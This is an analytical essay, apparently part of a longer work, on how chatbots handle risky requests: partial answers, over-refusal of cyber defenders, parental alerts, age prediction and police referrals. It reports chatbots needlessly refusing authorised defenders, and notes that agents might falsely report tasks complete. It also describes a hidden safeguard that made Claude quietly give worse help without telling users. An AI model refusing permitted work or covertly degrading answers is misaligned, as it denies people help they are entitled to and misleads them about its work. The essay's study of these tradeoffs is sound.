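A parent finds a toddler next to an open bottle of weedkiller and types, "How much weedkiller is dangerous for a small child?" Someone who has taken a lot of painkillers asks how many are too many. A network administrator asks how a program she found on a server comes back after every restart. A poisoner could send the first message, a person planning suicide the second, and an intruder the third.

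The parent needs to call a poison centre or an ambulance immediately and have the bottle at hand. Knowing the dangerous dose would help them little, and could do harm if they work out that the child probably drank less and decide to wait. The person who took the painkillers also needs urgent medical advice, since some overdoses cause few symptoms at first. In both cases, the chatbot can leave out the dose and still give the most important help. The administrator is harder to help this way, because she needs the same explanation that an intruder would want.

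### One question from 1,000 people

A chatbot can't tell which of these people is asking, and it will give much the same reply to all of them. Anthropic therefore suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to the whole group, which makes each reply more like a policy than an individual choice. Its example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Anthropic thinks Claude can probably answer, because most people who ask are probably curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and a warning gives little help to the few who mean harm. It wants Claude to be more hesitant about giving step-by-step instructions.

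Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask the weedkiller question. Of these, 10 are parents in an emergency, 1 wants to poison someone, and the other 989 are curious or are childproofing a shed. A refusal does 100 units of harm to each parent through delay and 1 unit to each of the 989 others. A poisoning does 10,000 units of harm. Answering raises the poisoner's chance of success by only 1 percentage point, because the information is easy to find elsewhere, so it does 100 units of expected harm.

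The chatbot can give both the dose and the emergency advice (a full answer), only the emergency advice (a partial answer), or neither (a refusal). A partial answer causes no harm to the parents and half a unit of harm to each of the 989 others, and it gives the poisoner no help. The table shows the total harm from each option, first with these numbers and then with some of them changed.

| Who is asking, and what the answer adds | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
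|---|---|---|---|
| 1 means harm, 10 emergencies, answer adds 1 point | 100 | 495 | 1,989 |
| 50 mean harm instead of 1 | 5,000 | 470 | 1,940 |
| 1 means harm, but the answer adds 30 points | 3,000 | 495 | 1,989 |
| The answer adds 30 points, and there are 30 emergencies | 3,000 | 485 | 3,969 |

In the first row, refusing does about 20 times as much harm as answering. If the chatbot could only answer in full or refuse, refusing would be better once at least 20 of the 1,000 senders meant harm, or once the answer added about 20 percentage points to a poisoner's chance of success. The last two rows have the same poisoner and the same answer, but refusing does more harm than answering in the row with 20 more parents in an emergency. The partial answer is best in every row except the first, where it withholds harmless information from 989 people to avoid a very small risk.

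Anthropic writes that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in a million, could use them to harm others. If refusing a million people harms each of them by 1 unit, the refusal is worthwhile only if answering the one dangerous person would add about a million units of expected harm, equal to 100 poisonings. A rule that strict makes sense for questions about weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but not for questions about weedkiller. Anthropic also accepts that Claude can help with some tasks even if most people asking mean harm, because the harm they could do is small or the others benefit greatly.

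### When people learn the rule

The table treats the number of people who mean harm as fixed, but people adapt to the rule. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* raises this objection with the example of a user who claims to be a nurse. If that claim is enough to get an answer, word will spread and others will make it too, so the rule has to work even when users mostly know it. A long chat history consistent with nursing is harder to fake than a single sentence. In the weedkiller case, if "my toddler just drank some" were enough to get the dose, a poisoner would write that. The partial answer avoids this problem because a poison centre's phone number is no use to a poisoner.

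*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content rather than the user's stated intent. The assessment covers how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to ask. These factors largely overlap with the table, and a company can adjust the resulting policy to the risk it will accept. Linder and colleagues argue that bans on whole topics block legitimate defenders and can still fail when an attacker disguises a request or splits it into parts.

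But a chatbot should not ignore stated intent. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister. Claude should refuse, although it would answer if he asked only how to whittle a knife. People have much more reason to invent an innocent purpose than a murderous one, so a chatbot can reasonably give more weight to a statement that counts against the user than to one in the user's favour.

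### How often chatbots refuse network defenders

Tests of needless refusal go back to XSTest (2024), a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from student teams defending live systems against professional attackers in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Because all the prompts came from defenders in an authorised exercise, the researchers counted every refusal as a false alarm.

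The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The table shows how refusal rates varied with the prompt's wording.

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
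| The same requests, reworded to remove that statement | 13.7% |
| Without a statement of authorisation in the first place | 11.6% |

Students who explained that they were allowed to do the work got more refusals. The rewording test is the best evidence that the explanation contributed to the refusals, because the underlying requests stayed the same. The comparison of prompts with and without words like "exploit" is weaker evidence, since students probably used those words more often for certain tasks. Campbell and colleagues report that models refused half of the prompts that combined such a word with a statement of authorisation, but the published percentages imply only about ten such prompts, so this refusal rate is very uncertain.

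Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make false ones. That distrust might be justified in general use, where a claim of authorisation is evidence of danger if attackers make it more often than defenders do. In this competition, however, the claim was always true. The researchers point out that authorisation in real security work is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role. A chatbot that could check a user's role through the employer's account system would have evidence that an attacker can't produce just by typing a sentence.

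Removing a few words from a blocklist wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict refusals from a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning. Given a random refused prompt and a random answered one, it rated the refused one more likely to be refused 83% of the time. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack-related words or a statement of authorisation did so 57% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The models seem to have refused requests whose overall meaning resembled that of harmful ones, which is true of many defensive questions.

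Refusals were most common in some of the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading logs. A student can rephrase a refused question or look up the answer, but an AI agent defending a network on its own may not be able to do either. If the agent made one hardening request and one malware request, and the refusals were independent, it would get help with both about 37% of the time. Refusals probably cluster on the same incidents, which would raise that figure, but to no more than 56% at these rates. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent could fail silently and report the job as complete while the system remained exposed.

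They also argue that needless refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can switch to a model with fewer restrictions. This argument is strong when any such model can answer the question, because a refusal then denies the attacker little. It is much weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software.

Because all the prompts were legitimate, the test measured how often models wrongly refused defenders but not how often they helped attackers, and a model that helped everyone would have scored perfectly. Llama may have refused less often because it distinguished attack from defence better, or because it refused fewer requests of every kind. Campbell and colleagues recommend measuring both errors, and cite a benchmark, FORTRESS, that does so. Their figures can't show how often current models refuse defenders, but newer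 models may well have the same difficulty, since attackers and defenders still ask about the same things.

### Answering the part that is safe

A partial answer can be much better than a refusal, but only if it includes what the person needs. Campbell and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it gave only generic guidance or advised consulting a professional. That was reasonable for students under attack, who needed technical details. But for the parent with the weedkiller, "call a professional now" is the most useful sentence in the reply. A test that doesn't account for what the user needed will therefore misjudge some replies.

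A partial answer can sometimes help even the defender. A chatbot could explain how to find and remove the program that keeps returning, and which settings to check for others like it, without writing a working copy. That would be enough for someone cleaning the server, but not for someone who has to build a harmless imitation to test whether the company's alarms detect it.

Anthropic's constitution lists ways in which Claude can be overcautious. They include refusing a reasonable request because of very unlikely harms, failing to consider alternatives to outright refusal, and giving a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why. By that standard, a partial answer should make clear what it leaves out. If the chatbot describes removal but won't supply code, it should tell the administrator so that she knows to look for the code elsewhere. Otherwise, she may assume that she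 has everything she needs.

Tests of partial answers have so far measured safety better than usefulness. OpenAI, which trains ChatGPT to give partial answers, reported that safe responses by its GPT-5.5 Instant model improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others when the model could use the safety summaries described earlier. This is encouraging, but a flat refusal can also be a safe response, so the figure doesn't show how much useful help the responses still gave.

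Partial answers can also fail by giving too much. In the Transluce simulations described earlier, chatbots sometimes urged a suicidal user to seek support and then supplied the harmful text. A fair test would have one group of experts judge how much each reply helps someone who means harm, and a second group judge how much it helps someone with a legitimate need. A refusal would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. In an emergency, the chatbot should give the urgent advice before it asks questions or explains what it has withheld, since a frightened parent may not read beyond the first line.

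### Limits that ignore the user's reason

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) described training ChatGPT to distinguish dangerous talk of violence from fictional, historical, political or personal talk. On 30 October, the company announced a limit that doesn't depend on that distinction. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will tell all users less about past mass attacks and the attackers, even if the same facts are available on other websites. It won't piece together how someone carried out an attack, for example by describing the weapons and where they came from, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. People can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

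The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". OpenAI also announced stricter limits for teenagers, which depend partly on an estimate of the user's age, and reported how many referrals it had made to the police.

If a rule ignores the user's reason for asking, nobody can get around it by claiming to be a historian. But it also makes errors that a more discriminating rule could avoid. ChatGPT will withhold details such as how an attacker obtained a gun, which a reporter may need to check whether a proposed law would have prevented the sale. It may also refuse a survivor who wants an accurate timeline of the attack, or a security planner comparing past attacks.

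A determined attacker can look up the details elsewhere, so a refusal prevents less harm, but the reporter can look them up too and so loses less. The strongest case for the limit may be that someone obsessed with past attackers might find companionship in a chatbot that is willing to discuss them for hours, which a news archive can't offer. If that is the main danger, limiting the detail in each reply is too broad, since most people who ask one factual question are not obsessed. A limit on long, repeated discussions would address the danger more directly.

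OpenAI's other measure looks at the whole conversation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to automatically end a chat that shows signs of a user fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Ending a chat is a stronger action than refusing one question. It can stop a conversation that is feeding an obsession, but the user can no longer explain a misunderstanding in that chat. If the danger is real, the chatbot loses a chance to encourage the person to get help.

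Waiting for several ended chats before pausing an account protects most users from a single mistake, but not those whose work resembles the danger. Suppose the system wrongly ends 1 in 500 ordinary chats, but 1 in 5 chats with a novelist whose book is about a school shooting, and that OpenAI pauses an account after three ended chats. Over 30 chats, an ordinary user has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of a mistaken pause, while the novelist has a 96% chance. The novelist's three alarms all have the same innocent cause, so the second and third add almost no evidence to the first. A human reviewer who read the chats together could recognise the novel, which a count of ended chats can't reveal.

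### Hidden and visible protection

A user whose chat is ended at least knows that something has happened, but some safeguards are hidden. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with one that applied to requests for help with developing the most advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still replied to these requests, but the safeguard made its help less effective and users were not told. Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, openly passed the user to a less powerful model. The company disclosed the hidden safeguard in its system card, the technical document published with the model, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

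Anthropic argued that enforcing the restriction this way avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Secrecy does make the restriction harder to evade, because a developer who gets a visible refusal knows which wording triggered it and can try another, while one who gets quietly weakened help may waste days on it. But an honest researcher whose request the safeguard has misjudged may waste days too, and may conclude that her method doesn't work when Claude deliberately wrote poor code for her.

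This difference changes how confident the system must be before it acts. Suppose a visible refusal does 1 unit of harm to a wrongly suspected user, because she has to go elsewhere, and prevents 10 units if the suspicion is correct. Refusing is then worthwhile when the probability that the suspicion is correct exceeds about 9%. Suppose that secretly weakening the answer prevents 20 units of harm but also does 20 units to a wrongly suspected user, through wasted work. That probability must then exceed 50%, so secret weakening requires much stronger evidence even though it prevents twice as much harm.

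A hidden safeguard also makes that evidence harder to get. Users can complain about a visible refusal, and a company that reads the complaints can find some of its false alarms. When the safeguard is hidden, users don't know there is a decision to appeal, and those who notice a poor answer will probably blame an ordinary mistake by the model. The company could still have experts review a sample of the affected conversations, but it would have no user reports to help it choose which ones.

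The harm can also reach users whose requests never trigger the safeguard. Once users know that a hidden safeguard exists, any of them may wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate. If this doubt does only 0.01 units of harm per request, it does about 100 units over 10,000 requests. Anthropic estimates that the safeguard would affect 3 of those requests. In the example above, that would prevent at most 60 units of harm, even if all three suspicions were correct.

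The safeguard also conflicted with what Anthropic asks of Claude. Askell and Carlsmith write that if Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make that clear, though it doesn't have to explain why, and that it should not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. The safeguard had the same result for the user as if Claude had broken these rules itself.

After strong criticism from developers, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Making the safeguard visible lets a wrongly suspected researcher notice the problem and use another tool, but she still doesn't get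 Claude's help. Whether Anthropic should withhold that help depends on how many of the people asking would use it to do harm, and how much it would add to what they could do without Claude.

Claude could tell the researcher that it is limiting its help without revealing which words triggered the limit. Someone determined to break the rules would learn that one attempt had failed and could try again, but the researcher would know not to trust the code and could ask Anthropic to review the decision.

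## Treating a user as a child and alerting a parent

ChatGPT applies stricter limits to accounts that seem to belong to minors, and OpenAI can alert a parent when a teenager's conversations suggest a crisis. The company has to guess the user's age and whether the danger is real. An alert can also harm a teenager whose parent isn't safe to tell, and the teenager's messages may contain no sign of that.

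### How ChatGPT estimates age

Users give a date of birth when they open an account, but OpenAI's age prediction model also uses how long the account has existed, when it is active and how usage changes over time, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user discusses. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI promised to apply teen settings whenever it was unsure of someone's age. This is a protective default, a step a system takes in every doubtful case.

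The model keeps predicting users' ages, so an adult can end up in teen mode after months of ordinary use. OpenAI then sends the user an email and a prompt to verify their age. The user gives a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company, which deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age. Adults who would rather not show their face or ID can keep using ChatGPT with the teen limits, which reduce content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent roleplay.

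Those limits could make the product much less useful for a crime novelist, and they may affect ordinary questions too. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version with a simulated child's account and found that ChatGPT often blocked harmless questions about anatomy homework, historical texts containing slurs and how to avoid being hacked.

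### Minors taken for adults, and adults taken for minors

According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. That would be 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since strengthened the system, so the rate may now be lower. No comparable figure exists for adults classified as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes "more than a few" adult subscribers stuck in teen mode but gives no rate.

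ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the family-media non-profit Common Sense Media. About 100 in every 1,000 users would then be minors. The table combines that proportion with the 12% figure and three invented error rates for adults. It assumes that age prediction alone determines whether a user is treated as a minor, although many teenagers enter their real age.

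| Share of adults misjudged | Minors treated as adults, of 100 | Adults treated as minors, of 900 | Share of teen-mode accounts that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 18 | 83% |
| 5% | 12 | 45 | 66% |
| 10% | 12 | 90 | 49% |

Applying teen settings in doubtful cases lowers the criterion for treating a user as a minor. Under the bell-curve model from the first section, catching 96 of the 100 minors in the middle row instead of 88 would mean misjudging about 130 adults instead of 45, or roughly ten more adults for each extra minor caught. The tradeoff is reasonable if an adult can correct the mistake in a minute with a selfie, but much less reasonable for someone who can't or won't verify their age.

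Verification is also more likely to correct the error for an adult in teen mode than for a 14-year-old in adult mode, because the adult has a reason to complain and the teenager usually doesn't. The Institute's testers tried to trigger a switch to teen mode on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to teen mode. A week may be too short for a model that relies on account history, and a few accounts can't establish a rate, but it is hard to think of stronger evidence of age than a user's own statement.

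### From a linked account to an alert

Age prediction alone doesn't lead to an alert, because a parent's account must first be linked to the teenager's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the current process:

1. The parent or the teenager sends an invitation, and the other accepts it. A teenager can link to only one parent. Either of them can end the link at any time, but if the teenager does so, OpenAI notifies the parent.
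2. Automated systems flag conversations that may show a serious risk of self-harm or, since September 2026, disordered eating.
3. Specially trained reviewers assess the concern and decide whether it warrants an alert.
4. OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest support. It doesn't include any of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't supply a transcript.

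OpenAI handles alerts about violence separately and may review them differently. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents when it permanently closes a teenager's account over violence, and it is gradually adding alerts for ended chats and temporary suspensions. It intends these alerts to exclude fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger.

OpenAI accepted in 2025 that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and thought this better than staying silent. How often these false alarms happen is unknown. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay said he wanted "hard numbers" on how many chats OpenAI flags, how many reviewers it has and how long they spend on each chat.

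Leaving the conversation out of the alert protects the teenager's privacy, but a parent then can't tell a farewell note from a scene in a short story. The parent has to ask, and the teenager may not know why. Alerts can also stop altogether if ChatGPT wrongly classifies a linked teenager as 18 or over, because that ends the link, although OpenAI informs both the parent and the teenager.

### A contact whom the user chooses

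On 7 May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a similar alert that adults can set up for themselves. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways the user could start a conversation with them. Reviewers assess the case, ideally within an hour, and the contact receives a short notice without chat details.

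Trusted Contact is optional and, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, open to adults in most countries, but only on personal accounts. It can't help people who never enrol, who may include some of the most isolated. But users can choose someone they trust and remove that person if the relationship worsens. They are also warned before the contact is alerted, so they can correct a misunderstanding first. OpenAI's description of the parental alert doesn't mention warning the teenager. The Institute recorded ChatGPT telling a teenager on a linked account that it wouldn't contact their parents.

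### The test that produced two alerts

In its October 2026 assessment, the Institute reported that testers sent 450 prompts from one account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The prompts produced only two parental alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and the other about disordered eating. Each arrived within an hour of testing on its topic, but neither included the time of the conversation. The alerts were not repeated as testing continued.

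The account produced two alerts for 251 worrying prompts, one for each of the two mental health concerns that the feature covers. The ratio of alerts to prompts, less than 1%, is the wrong measure because a parent needs to learn that a child is suicidal once, or perhaps a few times, rather than after every message. Many of the prompts also concerned conditions such as psychosis or depression, which are not alert categories in themselves. The worse result came before the launch of teen mode, when an account with 541 such prompts also produced two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message.

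A second experiment gives better evidence of failures to alert parents. The testers created more than a dozen linked accounts with no chat history and played four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The messages were explicit from the start, including "I just need to make a plan to end it", but no alert arrived for any account.

OpenAI objected that new links between accounts take time to become active because it must first check that it isn't connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. Its representative told Tech Times UK that this can take several hours (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked. The Institute stood by its findings, replying that some accounts had been linked for longer than the roughly three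 hours OpenAI specified.

The objection weakens the experiment but doesn't invalidate it. If only six of the accounts had been linked for long enough, a true hit rate of 50% would produce six misses less than 2% of the time, and a rate of 39% would do so only one time in 20. However, the accounts shared scripts, so they weren't six independent trials. Eating-disorder alerts also did not exist before 10 September.

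The Institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on the severity of a message. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit others. The automated system may have missed the new accounts, or the reviewers may have decided not to send an alert after it flagged them. Better software would fix only the first problem.

Like the Transluce simulations, the test can't measure false alarms, because every linked account in the alert tests belonged to a simulated teenager in crisis. In the main run, 199 prompts did not warrant a crisis resource, but they came from the same account as the 251 that did, so an alert would have been right about the child even if one of the 199 had triggered it. To measure false alarms, the testers would also need linked accounts for teenagers who are in no danger but write dark stories, research suicide for a health class or complain about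 their parents.

### Is the parent safe to tell?

One of the Institute's simulated teenagers, Amara, is 14 and suicidal and lives with an abusive father. Testers writing as Amara sent messages including "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." The Institute counted the missing alerts as failures, as they would be for most families. An alert to Amara's father would have been accurate about the crisis but might still have put her in more danger.

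As in the Cruise crash, the system can correctly detect an emergency but choose the wrong response because it lacks a second fact. The table gives invented values for the effect of sending an alert compared with not sending one.

| | The parent is safe to tell | The parent is abusive, or would reject a gay child |
|---|---|---|
| **Teenager in crisis** | +50: the parent stays close and finds help | −60: the crisis continues, and the parent punishes the teenager or throws them out |
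| **Teenager not in crisis** | −2: an awkward conversation | −40: the parent interrogates the teenager and searches their phone |

If the crisis is certain, an alert does more good than harm as long as the chance of an unsafe parent is below 50/110, or 45%. If half the alerts are false, the limit falls to about 32%. Few groups of families would have a share of unsafe parents near either limit. If 5 parents in 100 were unsafe, 100 correct alerts would bring 4,750 units of benefit and 300 of harm. But the five teenagers with unsafe parents would bear all the harm, and detecting crises more accurately would not protect them.

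An alert to parents can expose a teenager's sexuality even if it doesn't mention it. Suppose a boy tells ChatGPT that he is gay and wants to die, and his parents receive a notice about self-harm. They will ask what is wrong, and may demand to read the chat on his phone. He then has to lie about the cause of his distress or tell them he is gay, which he had good reason to keep from them.

Unsafe parents may be more common among families who receive alerts than among families in general, since abuse at home can cause the crisis. The linking requirement can reduce their share, because a teenager who fears a parent may decline the invitation to link accounts. But a controlling parent can insist, and will be notified if the teenager later ends the link. Some conversations, like Amara's, also contain evidence that a parent is unsafe. If a message like hers raises the chance of an unsafe parent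 to 70%, an alert does 27 units of net harm on average, even when the crisis is certain to be real. The reviewers are well placed to notice such messages, but OpenAI's published rules don't mention an exception for a parent whom the teenager describes as dangerous.

A teenager who learns about the alerts may open an account with a false age or stop confiding in ChatGPT, as the clients described earlier stopped confiding in a professional after she reported them.

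### What school monitoring shows about false alarms

American schools have used similar alerts for years. Gaggle, one of the best-known suppliers, scans what students write on school accounts and alerts staff. An Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025) found that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues. Over 200 came from homework. In one photography class, students had to go to the principal's office because Gaggle had detected possible nudity.

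About one alert in three was therefore worth staff attention, which is better than the 15% in the first section's invented example. But the Lawrence figure covers many kinds of concern, and no one can tell from the district's records which students in danger Gaggle missed. Such counts are rare because companies keep their false-alarm rates private, so outsiders learn them only when a school does its own tally.

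Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district, in a single year, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One of them, Bryn, had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. She was glad the school was being careful but thought it "a bit much". Chele Pierce, a counsellor at another school, found even false alarms useful because they let her meet students she didn't know.

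Her point depends on who receives the alert. A counsellor can talk to the student before deciding whether to call home, and may learn that home is the problem. An alert sent directly to a parent skips that step. MMGuardian, a phone-monitoring app, alerts parents directly and has flagged more than 1.5 million cases of possible imminent suicide risk. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* reports that nobody has independently validated these alerts, so most of them could be false alarms triggered by song lyrics or jokes.

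*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a wellness chatbot for schools that tells the student its concern and asks, "did I get that right?" before it notifies school staff. If the student confirms a serious problem, the chatbot gives a hotline number, helps with a safety plan and notifies staff. If the student says no, a clinician checks the chat within 24 hours. The student can therefore correct a mistake, but can't avoid the check by denying a real danger. However, a suicidal student who says no may wait up to a day for help.

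### Why parents and clinicians want the alert

eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* quotes Maria Raine, whose son Adam died at 16, objecting that ChatGPT "doesn't do anything" even when "it knows that he's suicidal with a plan". A parent who knows about the danger can sit with a child through the night, lock away medicines and drive to a hospital. A helpline number leaves it to the teenager to ask for help, which they may be least able to do when the danger is greatest.

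Psychologists also regard connection with other people as one of the strongest protections against suicide. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, made that argument for Trusted Contact, but he also stressed users' choice and autonomy, and teenagers have less of both under parental controls. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites research that found most parents, teachers and school administrators support online monitoring to detect students at risk, while students' views are mixed.

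Some services for teenagers already act faster than ChatGPT. When the Institute tested mental health apps for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A call can do more than a notice that gives no time or details, because the caller can explain the concern, hear how the parent reacts and suggest what to do next. If the parent reacts angrily, the caller will know and can try to reach another adult.

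## Reporting a user to the police

A police referral is a company's own report of a user to the police, made without any legal demand. It can stop an attack that nobody else has noticed, but it can also send officers to the home of someone who was joking or venting. Unlike a parent who receives an alert about their teenager, officers usually know little about the person, and they may arrive armed, search the home or make an arrest. In 2026 critics criticized OpenAI for not reporting a user who later killed eight people, and Anthropic for reporting a user who said he had been joking. At both companies, staff decide whether to report a user after software flags a conversation, so these cases differ from those in which an AI agent contacts the authorities itself.

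### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the staff review in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Staff considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

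About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to press reports summarised in Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson PC is a law firm that has sued OpenAI over other deaths, and it wrote the page to find clients. But the page's facts come from the Wall Street Journal and other news outlets, and OpenAI has confirmed some of them.

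On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, the 18-year-old user killed two family members at home and then five children and an educator at a secondary school in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the user then died by suicide. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

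After the killings, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that it doesn't report users more readily because too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That harm is real, and a company that ignored it would report too many users. But the ban was a weak substitute for a report, because it removed one account without changing the user's intentions or alerting anyone outside the company. The user also had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users had missed. The company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

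In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria several months earlier with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The new criteria account for users who may be about to commit violence even though they have not discussed the target, means and timing in the chat. OpenAI would report the June account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. In April, OpenAI still described its test as an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The wording of the threshold has hardly changed, but reviewers can now conclude that a case meets it on less evidence.

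It is hard to know how much to trust the promise, because the people who made it already knew the outcome. A fairer test would mix the June file with files from other banned accounts, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask reviewers who don't know the case which accounts they would report. The test would also show how many of the other accounts meet the new criteria, a number O'Leary does not give. The revision was plainly an improvement if that number is three. It might still be right at 3,000, but it would send police to many people who were never going to attack anyone.

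It is also uncertain whether a report would have prevented the killings. Mother Jones notes that local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by the attacker. A report could still have told them a lot, because two weak warnings can amount to a strong one when the same person sees both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that what the police knew implied a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, and that the conversations were 50 times as likely to come from a future attacker as from anyone else. The conversations would raise OpenAI's estimate from something like 1 in a million, since it knew nothing of the local history, to 1 in 20,000. They would raise the police's estimate to about 5%, as long as the two pieces of evidence were independent.

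### Threats that users later explained away

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday at 9 a.m. and banned the account. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) takes these details from the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. The man told the Standard that he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by 4 September, when the Standard published its article. An Anthropic spokesperson called the report to police an example of the company's safeguards "working as intended".

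The Florida case began the next month, at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, when a 30-year-old woman told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Early the next morning she said she had got a new gun. According to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages and its reviewers judged them serious enough to report. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and she faces a felony charge with a maximum sentence of 15 years. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary" (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*).

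Neither explanation settles whether the report was a false alarm, because someone who had meant every word would have good reason to say the same thing afterwards. The arrest doesn't settle it either, because the Florida statute covers written threats of a mass shooting, and prosecutors can seek a conviction without proving that she would have fired a shot. People write things in diaries that they would never do, but they also sometimes write down what they are about to do, and a new gun is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

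Police referrals are unusually hard to check because, when officers visit someone who has threatened an attack and none follows, the visit may have prevented it or there may never have been any danger. By contrast, a doctor who sends someone to hospital with suspected ketoacidosis learns from a blood test whether the suspicion was right. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes a man in South Korea who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Anthropic sent his messages and personal data to the FBI, and the police who visited him found no dangerous materials. That makes an attack less likely, but it is weak evidence about what he intended. Even a conviction, such as the one that followed a report to the FBI about a former Goldman Sachs analyst, establishes that a crime took place but may not show that an attack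 would have followed.

Anthropic's own staff have doubted some of the threats they reported. According to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), the company made at least nine reports to the San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to its executives and employees. Five were based on conversations with Claude or with its customer support service. In July, a user wrote that they would bring 20 pounds of explosive to the company's office that afternoon, and Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic filed a police report the next day, but its analyst told officers that he didn't consider the threat credible because no attack had occurred. In a case in August, the employee who spoke to police wasn't worried for his own safety but wanted the incident on record.

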